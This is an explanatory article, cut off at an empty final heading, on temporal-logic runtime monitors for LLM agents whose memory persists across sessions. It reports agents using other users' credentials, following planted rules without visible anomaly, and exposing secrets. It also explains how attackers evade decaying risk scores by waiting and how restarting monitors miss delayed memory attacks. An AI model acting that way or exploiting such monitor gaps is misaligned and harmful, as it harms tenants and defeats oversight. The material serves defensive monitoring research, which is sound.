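# Temporal-logic runtime monitors for safety properties that span an LLM agent's sessions

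## What is a cross-session safety property, and what does a monitor do?

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the events another system emits, one at a time, and checks them against a formal rule. The rule is often a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, such as "no payment goes out without an earlier approval". *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the research community that studies these monitors to a workshop that began in 2001. Projects such as *VIGIL* (2026) have applied the method to agents that run on large language models (LLMs).

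A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. It is cross-session when the bad thing involves events from more than one run of the agent. One example is "No memory entry later causes a cross-tenant read." Under this rule, a note the agent stored on Monday must not lead it to open a different customer's records on Thursday. An agent can break the rule through a series of runs that mostly look ordinary.

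### Agents, sessions, memory and tenants

An LLM by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, lets it act. Anthropic defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use when accomplishing a task", while the software developer Simon Willison says an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In one turn of the loop, known as a tool call, the model requests an action, such as fetching a web page or querying a database. The harness executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Because tool calls pass through the harness, it is a natural place to record them.

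A session is one bounded run of an agent for one user or task. When it ends, the harness discards the context, the text that the model had in view. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, calls agents that keep nothing between sessions "episodic". It is easy to reason about the safety of episodic agents. If the current prompt is clean and the agent is authorised to make its current tool calls, it is behaving well, and nobody needs to check earlier sessions.

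Persistent memory lets an agent carry state from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes an agent that creates, reads, updates and deletes files in a directory that outlasts the session. The agent reads files when it needs them instead of loading the whole directory at the start. A memory entry is an item that an agent stores in one session and can retrieve in a later one. For safety, it matters whether stored state can affect later actions, and how long the agent runs matters little. By Ding and colleagues' definition, an agent that wakes once a day and consults its notes is "always-on", while one that runs without pause but resets between requests is episodic. They argue that the single-session safety argument fails for always-on agents, because an entry that an attacker plants during an ordinary interaction can take effect long after the attacker's session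 has ended. Filtering the current prompt does not fix this, because the harmful entry is already in memory.

Many agent systems also serve several tenants, which are customers or organisations whose data must be kept separate. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools), describes several ways data can leak between tenants. In one, tenants share a search index that finds documents by the closeness of their numerical representations, and a tenant crafts a query whose representation is close to that of another tenant's private document. *Securing the Agent* (2026) proposes an architecture in which all tenants share one model, but the system tags each document with its tenant's attributes on entry, and every fragment of the document inherits those tags. A monitor can use them to identify a record's owner.

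### A violation spread over three sessions

Suppose an agent serves tenants A and B. In session 1, working for tenant A, it reads a web page and writes memory entry m1, a note that questions about late deliveries go to record r9. In session 2, it retrieves m1 and saves a summary of what it knows about deliveries as entry m2. In session 3, again working for tenant A, it retrieves m2 and reads record r9, which belongs to tenant B.

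A monitor works on events. For Bartocci and colleagues an event is any observation about a system, and a trace is a finite sequence of events. They stress that the choice of events is part of writing the specification, because it fixes which properties anyone can describe. Four kinds of event are enough for this story:

- write(session, entry): the session stores a memory entry.
- retrieve(session, entry): the session loads an entry into its context.
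- derive(new entry, old entry): the content of the new entry comes from the old one.
- read(session, acting tenant, record, owner): the session reads a record on behalf of one tenant, and the record has an owner.

In *VIGIL* the trace covers a single run of the agent. A cross-session rule needs a longer trace, covering all the sessions in order. Here it has six events.

| Step | Event | How the event looks alone |
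|---|---|---|
| 1 | write(1, m1) | Ordinary: the agent has a memory in order to store notes |
| 2 | retrieve(2, m1) | Ordinary: the entry comes from the same tenant's work |
| 3 | write(2, m2) | Ordinary |
| 4 | derive(m2, m1) | Ordinary: summaries draw on older notes |
| 5 | retrieve(3, m2) | Ordinary |
| 6 | read(3, A, r9, B) | Suspicious: the acting tenant and the owner differ |

A reviewer would have no reason to object to anything before step 6. The web page visit does not appear because none of the four event types covers it, so a monitor with only these events cannot distinguish a note copied from a stranger's page from one the user dictated.

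A simpler rule, that the acting tenant must always be the record's owner, would catch step 6 without any knowledge of the earlier sessions. A system that can enforce this rule should do so. But the rule leaves m1 and m2 in the store, where the next session will find them, and it doesn't help an operator trace the problem back to session 1. It also works poorly when one caller may legitimately see several tenants' data, as an outside accountant might.

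Access checks can let the read through in this situation. Multi-tenant tools commonly accept a tenant identifier from the caller and check that the caller may access that tenant. When the caller is an agent, the LLM chooses the identifier, and its context may contain an attacker's instructions. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this arrangement on several models. In 41 trials, the agent was given a plausible pretext for an out-of-scope request. It made the request in 26 of them, and the tool, whose check was working correctly, served all 26. The paper proposes removing the tenant identifier from the tool's interface and tying each call to a verified credential that the agent cannot alter. That would stop step 6 if the credential for session 3 covered only tenant A. If the credential covered both tenants, the read would still be possible, and whether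 it was legitimate would depend on what led the agent to it, for which the evidence is in steps 1 to 5.

### How runtime verification differs from testing and model checking

In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. They define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A monitor can work online, as the system runs, or offline, on recorded logs. The simplest verdicts are "true" and "false". Leucker and Schallhart argue for adding "inconclusive", because a run that has satisfied the property so far may still violate it at the next event.

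Model checking examines every execution that a mathematical model of the system allows, so a positive result covers behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A model checker checks whether the set of traces the model allows lies inside the set that satisfies the property, while a monitor checks whether a single trace belongs to the second set. The monitor's problem is easier. When nondeterministic finite automata (simple machines with finitely many states) describe the sets, containment is PSPACE-complete, while membership is only NLOGSPACE-complete, a much lower complexity class.

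A monitor also needs no model of the system. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls a system a "black box" if an observer can know it only through its executions, and for practical purposes an LLM agent is one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds it currently impractical to verify a whole system in advance if its pipeline contains an LLM. It recommends runtime verification as a complement to such proofs, and explicitly not as a replacement. A trace with no violations shows only that the agent followed the rule on this occasion, not what it would have done with a different web page in session 1.

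Testing shares that limitation. Leucker and Schallhart describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing. A tester chooses inputs, runs the system and compares its output with the expected result, whereas a monitor works with whatever inputs users and web pages supply. It continues to do so after release, which is why they also speak of "testing forever". To find the fault in the example, a tester would have had to think of the page, the note and the summary beforehand and run three sessions in the right order, but a monitor only has to be running when those sessions occur.

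Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short horizons. A chain that runs from a web page through two memory entries to a database is much longer than those horizons.

### Four temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is the usual starting point for writing a monitor's rule. It combines statements that are true or false at each point of a trace, using "and", "or", "not" and "if", and adds operators that refer to other points of the trace. Four of these operators matter most here.

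- "Always p" means that p holds now and at every later point. Example: always, the acting tenant of a read is the owner of the record.
- "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later point. Example: the agent eventually deletes entry m1.
- "ONCE p" means that p held at some earlier point, or holds now. Example: the user has at some point approved access to the archive.
- "p SINCE q" means that q held at some point and p has held at every point after it, up to now. Example: nobody has revoked the permission since the user granted it.

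A monitor can evaluate the operators ONCE and SINCE at each event because they refer to the past, whereas "always" and "eventually" depend on events that have not happened yet. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) shows how to do this without storing the trace. ONCE p is true now if p is true now, or if ONCE p was true at the previous event. p SINCE q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p SINCE q was true at the previous event. The monitor therefore keeps only one yes-or-no value for each such operator and updates it at every event, however long the log is.

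That efficiency depends on a fixed list of yes-or-no statements. "The user has approved access" is a single statement, but "this session has retrieved an entry" stands for a separate statement for each pair of session and entry, and plain LTL has no variables to range over them. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds time limits and variables over data, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for policies on agents' tool use.

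### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two basic kinds of program property. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen. One of the paper's examples is mutual exclusion, where the bad thing is two processes being in a protected section of code at the same time. A liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" does happen, such as the program terminating or every request for service eventually succeeding. For the agent with two tenants, "no session for one tenant reads the other's records" is a safety property, and "the agent eventually carries out every request to delete a memory entry" is a liveness property.

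This distinction determines which violations a monitor can report. A safety property fails at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the failure. The trace up to that point is called a "bad prefix", and a monitor can raise an alarm there. A liveness property has no such point. However long an agent has ignored a deletion request, it may still comply later, so no finite trace proves that it never will.

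Safety properties also suit operators that look backwards. Roşu (2012) proved in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always P", where P concerns only the trace up to the present moment. For example, "event a comes before event b" becomes "always, if b happens, then ONCE a". The rule about memory can take the same form, with the monitor checking, whenever a read crosses from one tenant to another, that no earlier memory entry led to it. But "led to" is hard to check, because the trace shows that the agent retrieved m2 before it read r9, not that it wouldn't have read r9 without m2.

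### What the monitor needs

To run such a check, a monitor needs the events, the rule and some retained state.

The monitor has to receive events, so someone must connect it to the agent system. Existing products record some of what the example requires. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, for instance, describes an audit log that lets a developer tell which agent and session a memory came from, which supplies the write events. The derive event is harder to get. A log may show that session 2 retrieved m1 and then wrote the summary m2, but those two entries would be the same whether or not the summary used m1.

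The rule has to be exact before a program can check it. Bartocci and colleagues point out that a specification in English may leave it unclear which property it describes, and the word "causes" has this problem. Somebody must first decide whether m1 counts as a cause of the read when the agent only ever saw m2.

Retained state is the information a monitor keeps from earlier events. When step 6 arrives, the monitor must still have a record that session 3 retrieved m2, that m2 derives from m1, and that session 1 wrote m1. By then the harness has discarded the contexts of sessions 1 and 2, so the monitor has to keep these facts in storage that outlasts every session. It cannot safely drop them while any session might still retrieve m1 or an entry derived from it.

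## Why do monitors that restart with each session miss violations?

A monitor that restarts with each session loses its stored state when the harness discards the agent's context. If a rule uses ONCE, the restart resets the operator's stored value to "no". Suppose a rule forbids reads across tenants if the agent has ever stored a note from an untrusted page. In the three-session example, the agent stored the note in session 1 and the monitor restarted twice, so the value is "no" at the read in session 3 and the monitor raises no alarm. A restart can also cause false alarms. If opening the archive requires prior approval and the user gave it last week, a restarted monitor has no record of the approval and wrongly flags the agent for opening the archive.

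Most safeguards for agents restart with each session. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Does Not Compose* that every input filter, check on individual calls and limit on permissions they know of resets its risk state when a run ends. How much this matters depends on whether harm builds up across sessions.

### Failures without an attacker

To find out how memory affects violations, *Remembering More, Risking More*, by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, counted an agent's violations over one Enron employee's mailbox, with 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The count rose over time, but it also rose for an agent with no memory. The emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse, so the trend could not show what memory had contributed.

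They therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory. After every 200 interactions in a stream of past work, they took a read-only copy of the agent's memory and had the model answer the same 40 requests using that copy. The same model also answered each request without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could match the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. An automated judge decided what was unsafe, and it agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 855 pairs.

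The researchers tested eight memory designs on controlled streams that imitated a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. Violation rates usually rose as the history grew. Designs that search broadly by meaning and keep entries for a long time reached about 0.3 to 0.5, while a short-term memory that favours recent entries stayed flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2. These rates are higher than they would be for typical requests, because the researchers picked requests that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run. With randomly sampled requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the history grew.

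The upward trend could come from the content of a longer history or from its order. To test this, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the history in blocks of 50 interactions, then shuffled the individual interactions. The trend persisted after both shuffles, although one design, which arranges its memory as a tree, had much lower rates after the full shuffle. They conclude that the accumulated content is the main cause and that order matters less.

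These violations are hard for a monitor to catch because there may be no bad write to find. In one example, the memory system read two authorised emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Storing the two emails was fine, and the summary was accurate but incomplete.

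The effect also appeared in agents with much more power over a computer. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own machine with access to files, credentials and a command line, and SecLaw is a similar platform. The researchers filled each agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes on unrelated work, then gave it 20 ordinary developer tasks. To detect exposed credentials, they put unique strings in the credential files and searched for them. None of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a credential without the added notes, but with 20,000 tokens of notes, each did so in two to seven of the 20 tasks (a rate of 0.10 to 0.35). No agent ever flagged its actions as unsafe. With so few tasks, the differences between models mean little, but exposure rose in all seven combinations.

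Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that inspects the request and the retrieved entries before the model answers. Its recall, the share of real violations it predicted, was 0.970 on the medical stream and 0.984 on the registrar stream. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), were only 0.692 and 0.573. These scores imply precision of roughly 0.54 and 0.40, so about 46% of its alarms on the medical stream and 60% on the registrar stream were false. The monitor keeps no state of its own from earlier sessions, but it still catches violations because the retrieved entries contain the relevant part of the past.

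### Exposure, behaviour and changed state

Memory shared between users can also let an agent act as the wrong person. If the agent notes Alice's password while working for Alice, it may retrieve the note while working for Bob. To find out when this does harm, So, Liu and colleagues (*Whose Credential Is It?*, 2026) separated three events: another user's credential reaches the prompt (exposure), the agent acts with it (behaviour), and the other user's account changes (state). They used AppWorld, a simulated environment in which 99 users have accounts on services such as Amazon and Gmail.

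With 763 past logins pooled in one store, another user's credential was among the top five retrieved notes for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Yet the agents rarely acted on it. One model, DeepSeek Flash, used another user's access in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. The probability of harm is therefore a product:

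Pr(state changes) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(misuse, given exposure) × Pr(state changes, given misuse)

The formula is exact in AppWorld because an agent can access another user's account only with a credential in its prompt, and nothing can change the account without that access. Where users share data, harm could also occur in other ways.

The middle factor can be large. In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's own credential for one app with somebody else's, labelled only as a record from earlier sessions. All seven models used it, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. When the user's own credential was also present, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for one model and from 31 to 0 for another. Adding the owner's name to an otherwise identical note also cut misuse, from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. But much of the misuse returned when the note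 named the wrong owner, so the name has to come from a trustworthy record of the data's origin.

These results help show which event a monitor should watch. An alarm triggered by exposure would have gone off for 99.5% of the tasks in the pooled store, and in almost all of them no misuse followed. An alarm triggered by changed state would miss most of the Gmail cases, because in those the agent only read the other person's mail. Task success is an even worse guide. In 29 runs, the agent used another user's access and still passed AppWorld's official check. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

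Watching behaviour avoids these problems, as long as the monitor can tell whose account each call enters. To do this, So and colleagues decoded the user name in each access token and matched it to a person. A per-session monitor could do the same and stop the purchase, but it could not trace the problem back to an earlier session, and neither could the simple rule that the tenant must equal the owner.

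Separating users' memories can prevent leaks between users at the source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which partitioning a pooled store, filtering its entries by owner, or checking ownership after retrieval each blocked leaks on its own. Separation is harder when some lessons should be shared. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory that sets, for each entry, which users and agents may read it. At most 0.02% of probes found a planted private fact where other users could read it, but 0.9% to 4.8%, depending on the version, found one user's preferences in another user's memory.

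### Attacks that wait for a later session

An attacker can exploit the same gap. Lin and colleagues point out that detection limited to single turns cannot observe both when an entry is planted and when it is later used. Tests confined to one interaction can therefore make an agent look safer than it is. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that leading agents remained vulnerable to delayed attacks even when attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded.

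*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the delayed part separately. Each of its 288 cases has two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters an instruction from a source with no authority to set rules, and the researchers check whether the agent keeps it in memory. They then remove the source and start the second session with a legitimate task. They ran all the cases three times on two agent systems, each with two models, for 3,456 episodes in total.

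When an agent had retained a rule from outside content, such as a document, it followed the rule in 59.38% to 76.39% of later sessions, depending on the configuration. On average, in 55.71% of these later sessions the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and showed no visible anomaly. A monitor that looked for failed tasks or erratic behaviour in the second session would have detected nothing in those cases.

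The percentages cover only cases in which the agent retained the rule, so they are not the overall chance that an attack succeeds. In the first session, the agent was also explicitly asked to adopt a working convention, which presumably made retention more likely. The two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025.

Another test in *MemHarmBench* placed unrelated sessions between exposure and use. After four of them, the share of initially retained rules that the agent still followed fell from 70% to 60% with one model and from 62.5% to 50% with the other. A monitor that remembered only the previous session would therefore miss many of these cases. Showing an LLM judge the entire history may not help either. In a small test in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), a judge that read one session at a time caught 14 of 26 attacks, one that read the full log caught 13,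 and one that read a bounded selection from all sessions caught 19.

### When remembering more does not help

There is a quick argument that restarts must eventually fail. If a defence stops 95% of attacks in each session, and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 sessions is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Wu and colleagues give this calculation but do not rest their case on it, because real failures are not independent. A fixed filter that blocks an attack once will block the same attack every time. In one of their own tests of a per-session defence, attack success rose from 2.9% over five sessions to 6.2% over ten, and was still 6.2% over twenty. (Their unit is one iteration of an unattended loop, which is roughly a session.)

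Their Proposition 2 does not assume independence. Take an episode of n sessions and let Vᵢ be everything the monitor can observe in session i, including any memory the agent recalls. A monitor that restarts each session decides whether to raise an alarm in session i from Vᵢ alone. Suppose the whole sequence V₁, …, Vₙ has the same joint distribution in harmful episodes as in benign ones. Then the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, so a monitor that catches 99% of harmful episodes also raises an alarm in 99% of benign ones.

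Whether the monitor raises an alarm at any point in the episode is a fixed function of the sequence V₁, …, Vₙ. If the sequence has the same distribution in both kinds of episode, so does the function's result, and the two alarm rates are equal. A more sophisticated monitor, or one with more computing power, only computes a different function of the same sequence, so its two rates are also equal.

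The conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, and the word "joint" in it is essential. Suppose each episode has two sessions, and a marker appears in half of all first sessions and half of all second sessions. In benign episodes it appears in both sessions or in neither, and in harmful episodes it appears in exactly one. Each session taken alone has the same distribution in both kinds of episode, but the pairs do not. A restarting monitor that raises an alarm at every marker would catch all the harmful episodes and flag half of the benign ones, so its detection and false-alarm rates differ. A monitor that kept a record of the first session could avoid all errors by raising an alarm only when the marker appears in exactly one of the two sessions.

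Restarting the monitor does not by itself make the assumption true. Wu and colleagues state that resetting the monitor's state does not remove old information that the agent recalls into the present session. The retrieval-time monitor on the medical stream, for example, reads the recalled entries directly. The assumption holds only if everything the monitor observes, including the recalled material, looks the same in harmful and benign episodes.

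If the assumption holds, giving the monitor a memory of the same observations does not help. Anything it stores is computed from V₁, …, Vₙ, so the stored state also has the same distribution in both kinds of episode. In the two-tenant example, the monitor gets the same six events whether the agent copied note m1 from a stranger's web page or an accountant entitled to see both tenants' data dictated it. Even if the monitor stores all six events, it has no basis for raising an alarm in only one of these cases.

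One extra event, recording where m1 came from, would distinguish the two cases. Under the second half of Proposition 2, if the system keeps evidence from outside the monitor's original view, and a known test on that evidence is positive in every harmful episode and in no benign one, a monitor that applies the test detects every harmful episode without false alarms. This is close to true by definition, but it helps distinguish two faults. One is that a restart erases the monitor's comparisons between sessions, which retained state can restore. The other is that nobody records the event that distinguishes harm from ordinary work, in which case retaining state doesn't help. Even perfect detection may come too late to prevent damage unless the check runs before the harmful action.

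### Should a monitor forgive?

A monitor that carries state forward still needs a rule for how long an old warning counts. Letting the warning fade has a drawback, even though an agent that has behaved well for a month probably deserves less suspicion than one that misbehaved yesterday. Wu and colleagues show this drawback with a simple risk score. After each session, the new score is the larger of the risk observed in that session and the old score multiplied by a discount. A gate blocks sensitive actions while the score is at or above a threshold.

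With evidence of 0.8, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, the score after one quiet session is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the gate stays shut. After two quiet sessions the score falls to 0.392, and the gate opens. An attacker who knows these values only has to wait. A slower discount lengthens the wait. At 0.99, the gate would open after 47 quiet sessions. But the wait doesn't grow with the agent's lifetime, so it hardly matters if the agent runs for long enough.

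The alternative is a latch. In Wu and colleagues' version the discount becomes 1, so that the score never falls, once a definite rule has been broken. Examples are tampering with stored memory, or raising an entry's trust level without a signed authorisation. A high score from a model's judgement does not set the latch by itself, which protects legitimate but risky-looking work from permanent suspicion. It also means that evidence which breaks no definite rule still fades. They compared the options on 200 attack episodes for each setting, changing only the rule for updating the score:

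| Quiet sessions before the attack | Attack success, score resets | Attack success, score decays | Attack success, score latches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

The decaying score goes from complete protection to almost none between the first and second quiet sessions, just as the arithmetic predicts.

### LoopHarness and its price

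The latch is one of five parts of LoopHarness, a defence that Wu and colleagues wrap around an agent's existing per-session safeguards. All five parts keep their state between sessions. The second controls which new work the agent may accept and keeps a record of what it has already rejected. The third checks stored memory for tampering, and the fourth compares the agent's claims with what its tools did. The fifth, called the governor, enforces limits and can halt the agent.

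Keeping the count across sessions makes it possible to bound the damage over the agent's whole run. Let B be the governor's budget of irreversible actions that break a recorded rule or come with evidence of an attack, and let m be the most irreversible actions that one session can execute. The governor halts the agent when the count reaches B. The agent can execute at most m of these actions between two checks, so the number of unauthorised actions that break a recorded rule can never exceed B + m − 1. Only a model's judgement can catch unauthorised actions that break no recorded rule. If it does so with probability at least δ in every session that contains one, the expected number of such actions is at most m/δ.

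With B = 5, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, for example, the two parts are 6 and 4, so the expected total is at most 10 however many sessions the agent runs. If the budget restarted with every session, the limit would grow with the number of sessions. The first part of the bound needs no model, but the second depends on δ, which is an assumption. The researchers tested it with 18 variants of adaptive attack, none of which ultimately succeeded, but they acknowledge that a finite set of attacks cannot prove that it holds for every possible history.

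In the main experiment, which ran 1,000 attack episodes in five families of 200, the overall attack success rate was 0.1% with LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% for the other configurations. On matching episodes without an attack, the agent completed 96.9% of the target tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% with no defence.

The size of that drop is less informative than it seems, because the researchers designed each attack family around one component of the defence. One family, for example, resubmits a job that the agent has already finished, which the governor can detect only because it keeps a record of finished jobs. Removing a single component raised the success rate of the attacks aimed at it by 96.0 to 97.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that each component works against those attacks, but much weaker evidence that the defence would stop attacks its designers did not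 anticipate.

A comparison with their other set of attacks tells us more about restarts. Those attacks left evidence inside a single session, and the per-session safeguards alone kept their success rate to the 6.2% mentioned earlier. In the main experiment, where nearly all the violations depended on records from outside the session, 97.6% of attacks succeeded with or without the same safeguards.

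The latch has a serious drawback, because the version that the researchers tested had no procedure for clearing it. In one test the attacker's only aim was to trigger the latch, and afterwards the agent did not complete all of its legitimate work in any episode, whereas an agent with no defence completed everything. Anyone able to trigger the latch could therefore shut the agent down. Wu and colleagues conclude that a system needs an authenticated way to clear a warning, limited to the matter that the warning concerned.

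The temporal operators can express each of these policies. A permanent latch uses ONCE to block an action if a warning has ever occurred, while a score that resets covers only warnings in the current session. For a single warning, a decaying score amounts to ONCE with a time limit. Wu and colleagues ask for a policy closer to SINCE, which blocks the action if no authorised clearance has occurred since the warning.

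## How is a cross-session property written in temporal logic?

Plain LTL has no variables, so it needs a separate yes-or-no statement for every combination of names. A rule about who reads whose data needs 6 statements for 3 tenants, one for each ordered pair, and 39,800 for 200 tenants. With 1,000 sessions and 5,000 entries, retrievals alone need 5 million. A program could generate these statements, but it would have to do so before the agent runs, and the agent keeps creating sessions and entries. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) criticises monitors based on propositional logic (logic without variables) because they cannot handle variables over infinite domains. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) notes that most runtime verification nevertheless used propositional logic.

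Leaving out the names would change the rule, though it would keep the list short. Suppose tenant B lets tenant A read its records. In one trace, the agent, working for A, then reads a record that belongs to B. In another, it reads one that belongs to C. Without names, both traces become "permission, then cross-tenant read", although only the read of C's record is a violation. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes the same confusion between approvals for different tasks. Running a separate copy of the monitor for each task solves the problem when the rule concerns one task at a time. But the memory rule connects a writing session, an entry and a reading session, so it would need a copy for every combination that arises.

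### The syntax and semantics of MFOTL

MFOTL uses variables to stand for names. It treats a trace as a sequence of databases D₁, D₂, … with timestamps τ₁ ≤ τ₂ ≤ …. Each database holds the facts of one time point, so at step 6 of the three-session example, the table "read" contains the single row (3, A, r9, B). A time point is a position in the trace, while a timestamp is a clock reading. Several time points may share a timestamp.

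In the definition by Basin and colleagues, every formula has one of these forms:

```
φ ::= x = y  |  x < y  |  p(x₁, …, xₙ)
   |  NOT φ  |  φ AND φ  |  EXISTS x. φ
   |  PREVIOUS[I] φ  |  NEXT[I] φ
   |  φ SINCE[I] φ   |  φ UNTIL[I] φ
```

Here x and y are variables or constants, p is the name of an event, and I is an interval of time, which is unlimited if the author leaves it out. Whether a formula holds depends on the time point i and on a valuation, which gives each variable a value:

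- p(x₁, …, xₙ) holds at i if the values of x₁, …, xₙ form a row of table p in Dᵢ.
- EXISTS x. φ holds at i if φ holds there for some value of x.
- PREVIOUS[I] φ holds at i if i > 1, the difference τᵢ − τᵢ₋₁ lies in I, and φ holds at i − 1.
- φ SINCE[I] ψ holds at i if there is a time point j ≤ i such that τᵢ − τⱼ lies in I, ψ holds at j, and φ holds at every k with j < k ≤ i.

NEXT and UNTIL are the corresponding operators for the future, and NOT and AND have their usual meaning. The other operators are abbreviations. ONCE[I] φ stands for "true SINCE[I] φ", and HISTORICALLY[I] φ, which means that φ has held throughout, stands for "NOT ONCE[I] NOT φ". *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) uses the same definitions on finite traces to check business process logs.

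A formula links two sessions through a shared variable, which keeps its value when a temporal operator moves to another time point. For example, if retrieve(s, m) holds today and write(q, m) held on Monday, both concern the same entry m.

### Violations as answers to a query

A policy usually has the form "always, for all x, φ". MonPoly, a monitoring tool for MFOTL, negates φ and leaves the variables free. At each time point it reports the values that make the negated formula true, and each set of values identifies a violation. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) illustrates this with a rule that nobody may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so on day 30 MonPoly reports (12000, Alice). Charlie withdraws $11,000 in two withdrawals 40 days apart, so MonPoly reports nothing about Charlie.

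The violation formula for cross-tenant reads is short:

```
V1:  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
```

The formula holds if session s, acting for tenant t, reads a record r whose owner u is not t. On the three-session trace, it is satisfied once, at step 6, with s = 3, t = A, r = r9 and u = B.

MonPoly stores intermediate results as finite tables, so it must reject formulas that could produce infinite ones. On its own, the condition NOT t = u is true of infinitely many pairs. In V1, the read event supplies a finite number of rows, and the condition only removes some of them. MonPoly therefore accepts a negated subformula with free variables only where another part of the formula limits their values, such as after "φ AND" or on the left of SINCE. Database theory has a similar restriction called safe range, and MonPoly checks its version before monitoring starts.

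Someone writing a policy can break the restriction without noticing. The MonPoly paper gives the example of a policy that requires some manager m to approve every published report within six days. If m is free in the negated formula, every conceivable manager who did not approve the report satisfies it. No particular manager is responsible for the missing approval, so the formula should test whether *any* manager approved the report, with m under EXISTS.

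Some monitors relax this restriction. The 2008 algorithm can remove it by representing infinite tables as automata, but this slows monitoring considerably. DejaVu, a monitor for past-time first-order logic, represents them as binary decision diagrams, a compact encoding of yes-or-no functions. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) keeps the tables finite but lets a monitor accept more formulas.

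### Adding memory to the rule

V1 has no memory entry in it. The obvious next step is to require that session s had retrieved an entry which another session wrote:

```
V2:  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
     AND ONCE (retrieve(s, m) AND ONCE (write(q, m) AND NOT q = s))
```

This has the intended meaning, but it is not safe-range. Inside the inner brackets, write(q, m) limits q and m but not s, and infinitely many values of s differ from q. A monitor like MonPoly would have to reject the formula unless an automatic rewrite repaired it first. Since the comparison of q and s does not depend on time, the author can move it outwards, to a place where retrieve(s, m) has already limited s:

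```
V2:  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u
     AND (ONCE (retrieve(s, m) AND (ONCE write(q, m)) AND NOT q = s))
```

At step 6 this version gives the same answer as V1, plus two more values, m = m2 and q = 2. The entry m2 comes from an earlier session, but it is not the original note, m1.

V2 requires only that the retrieval came before the read. A session may retrieve an old note about date formats and then read another tenant's record because the user asked for it, and V2 still matches. If the agent opens its memory at the start of every session, nearly every session satisfies the memory clause and V2 matches almost everything that V1 does. V2 can also miss a violation, such as when the harness pastes stored notes into the prompt without logging a retrieval.

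To express "causes", the formula needs a statement that the entry influenced the request:

```
V3:  read(s, t, r, u) AND NOT t = u AND influenced(m, s, r)
```

In the logic, "influenced" is another table that something outside the formula has to fill. If the harness fills it with every entry the session has retrieved, V3 is no more precise than V2. Whether a row belongs in that table is a question about causation, which we cannot settle with temporal logic.

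The next table compares the formulas on four cases, assuming for V3 that "influenced" is accurate.

| Case | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-session example | Match | Match | Match |
| The user asks for another tenant's record, and the session has also retrieved an unrelated old note | Match | Match | No match |
| The user asks for another tenant's record, and the session has retrieved nothing | Match | No match | No match |
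| The agent summarises B's record while working for B, then retrieves the summary while working for A | No match | No match | No match |

Only the three-session example breaks the rule "no memory entry later causes a cross-tenant read", so V3 gives the right result in all four cases. But in the last case, B's data has reached a session for A, and no formula matches because the agent read the record only on B's behalf.

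### When V1 is enough

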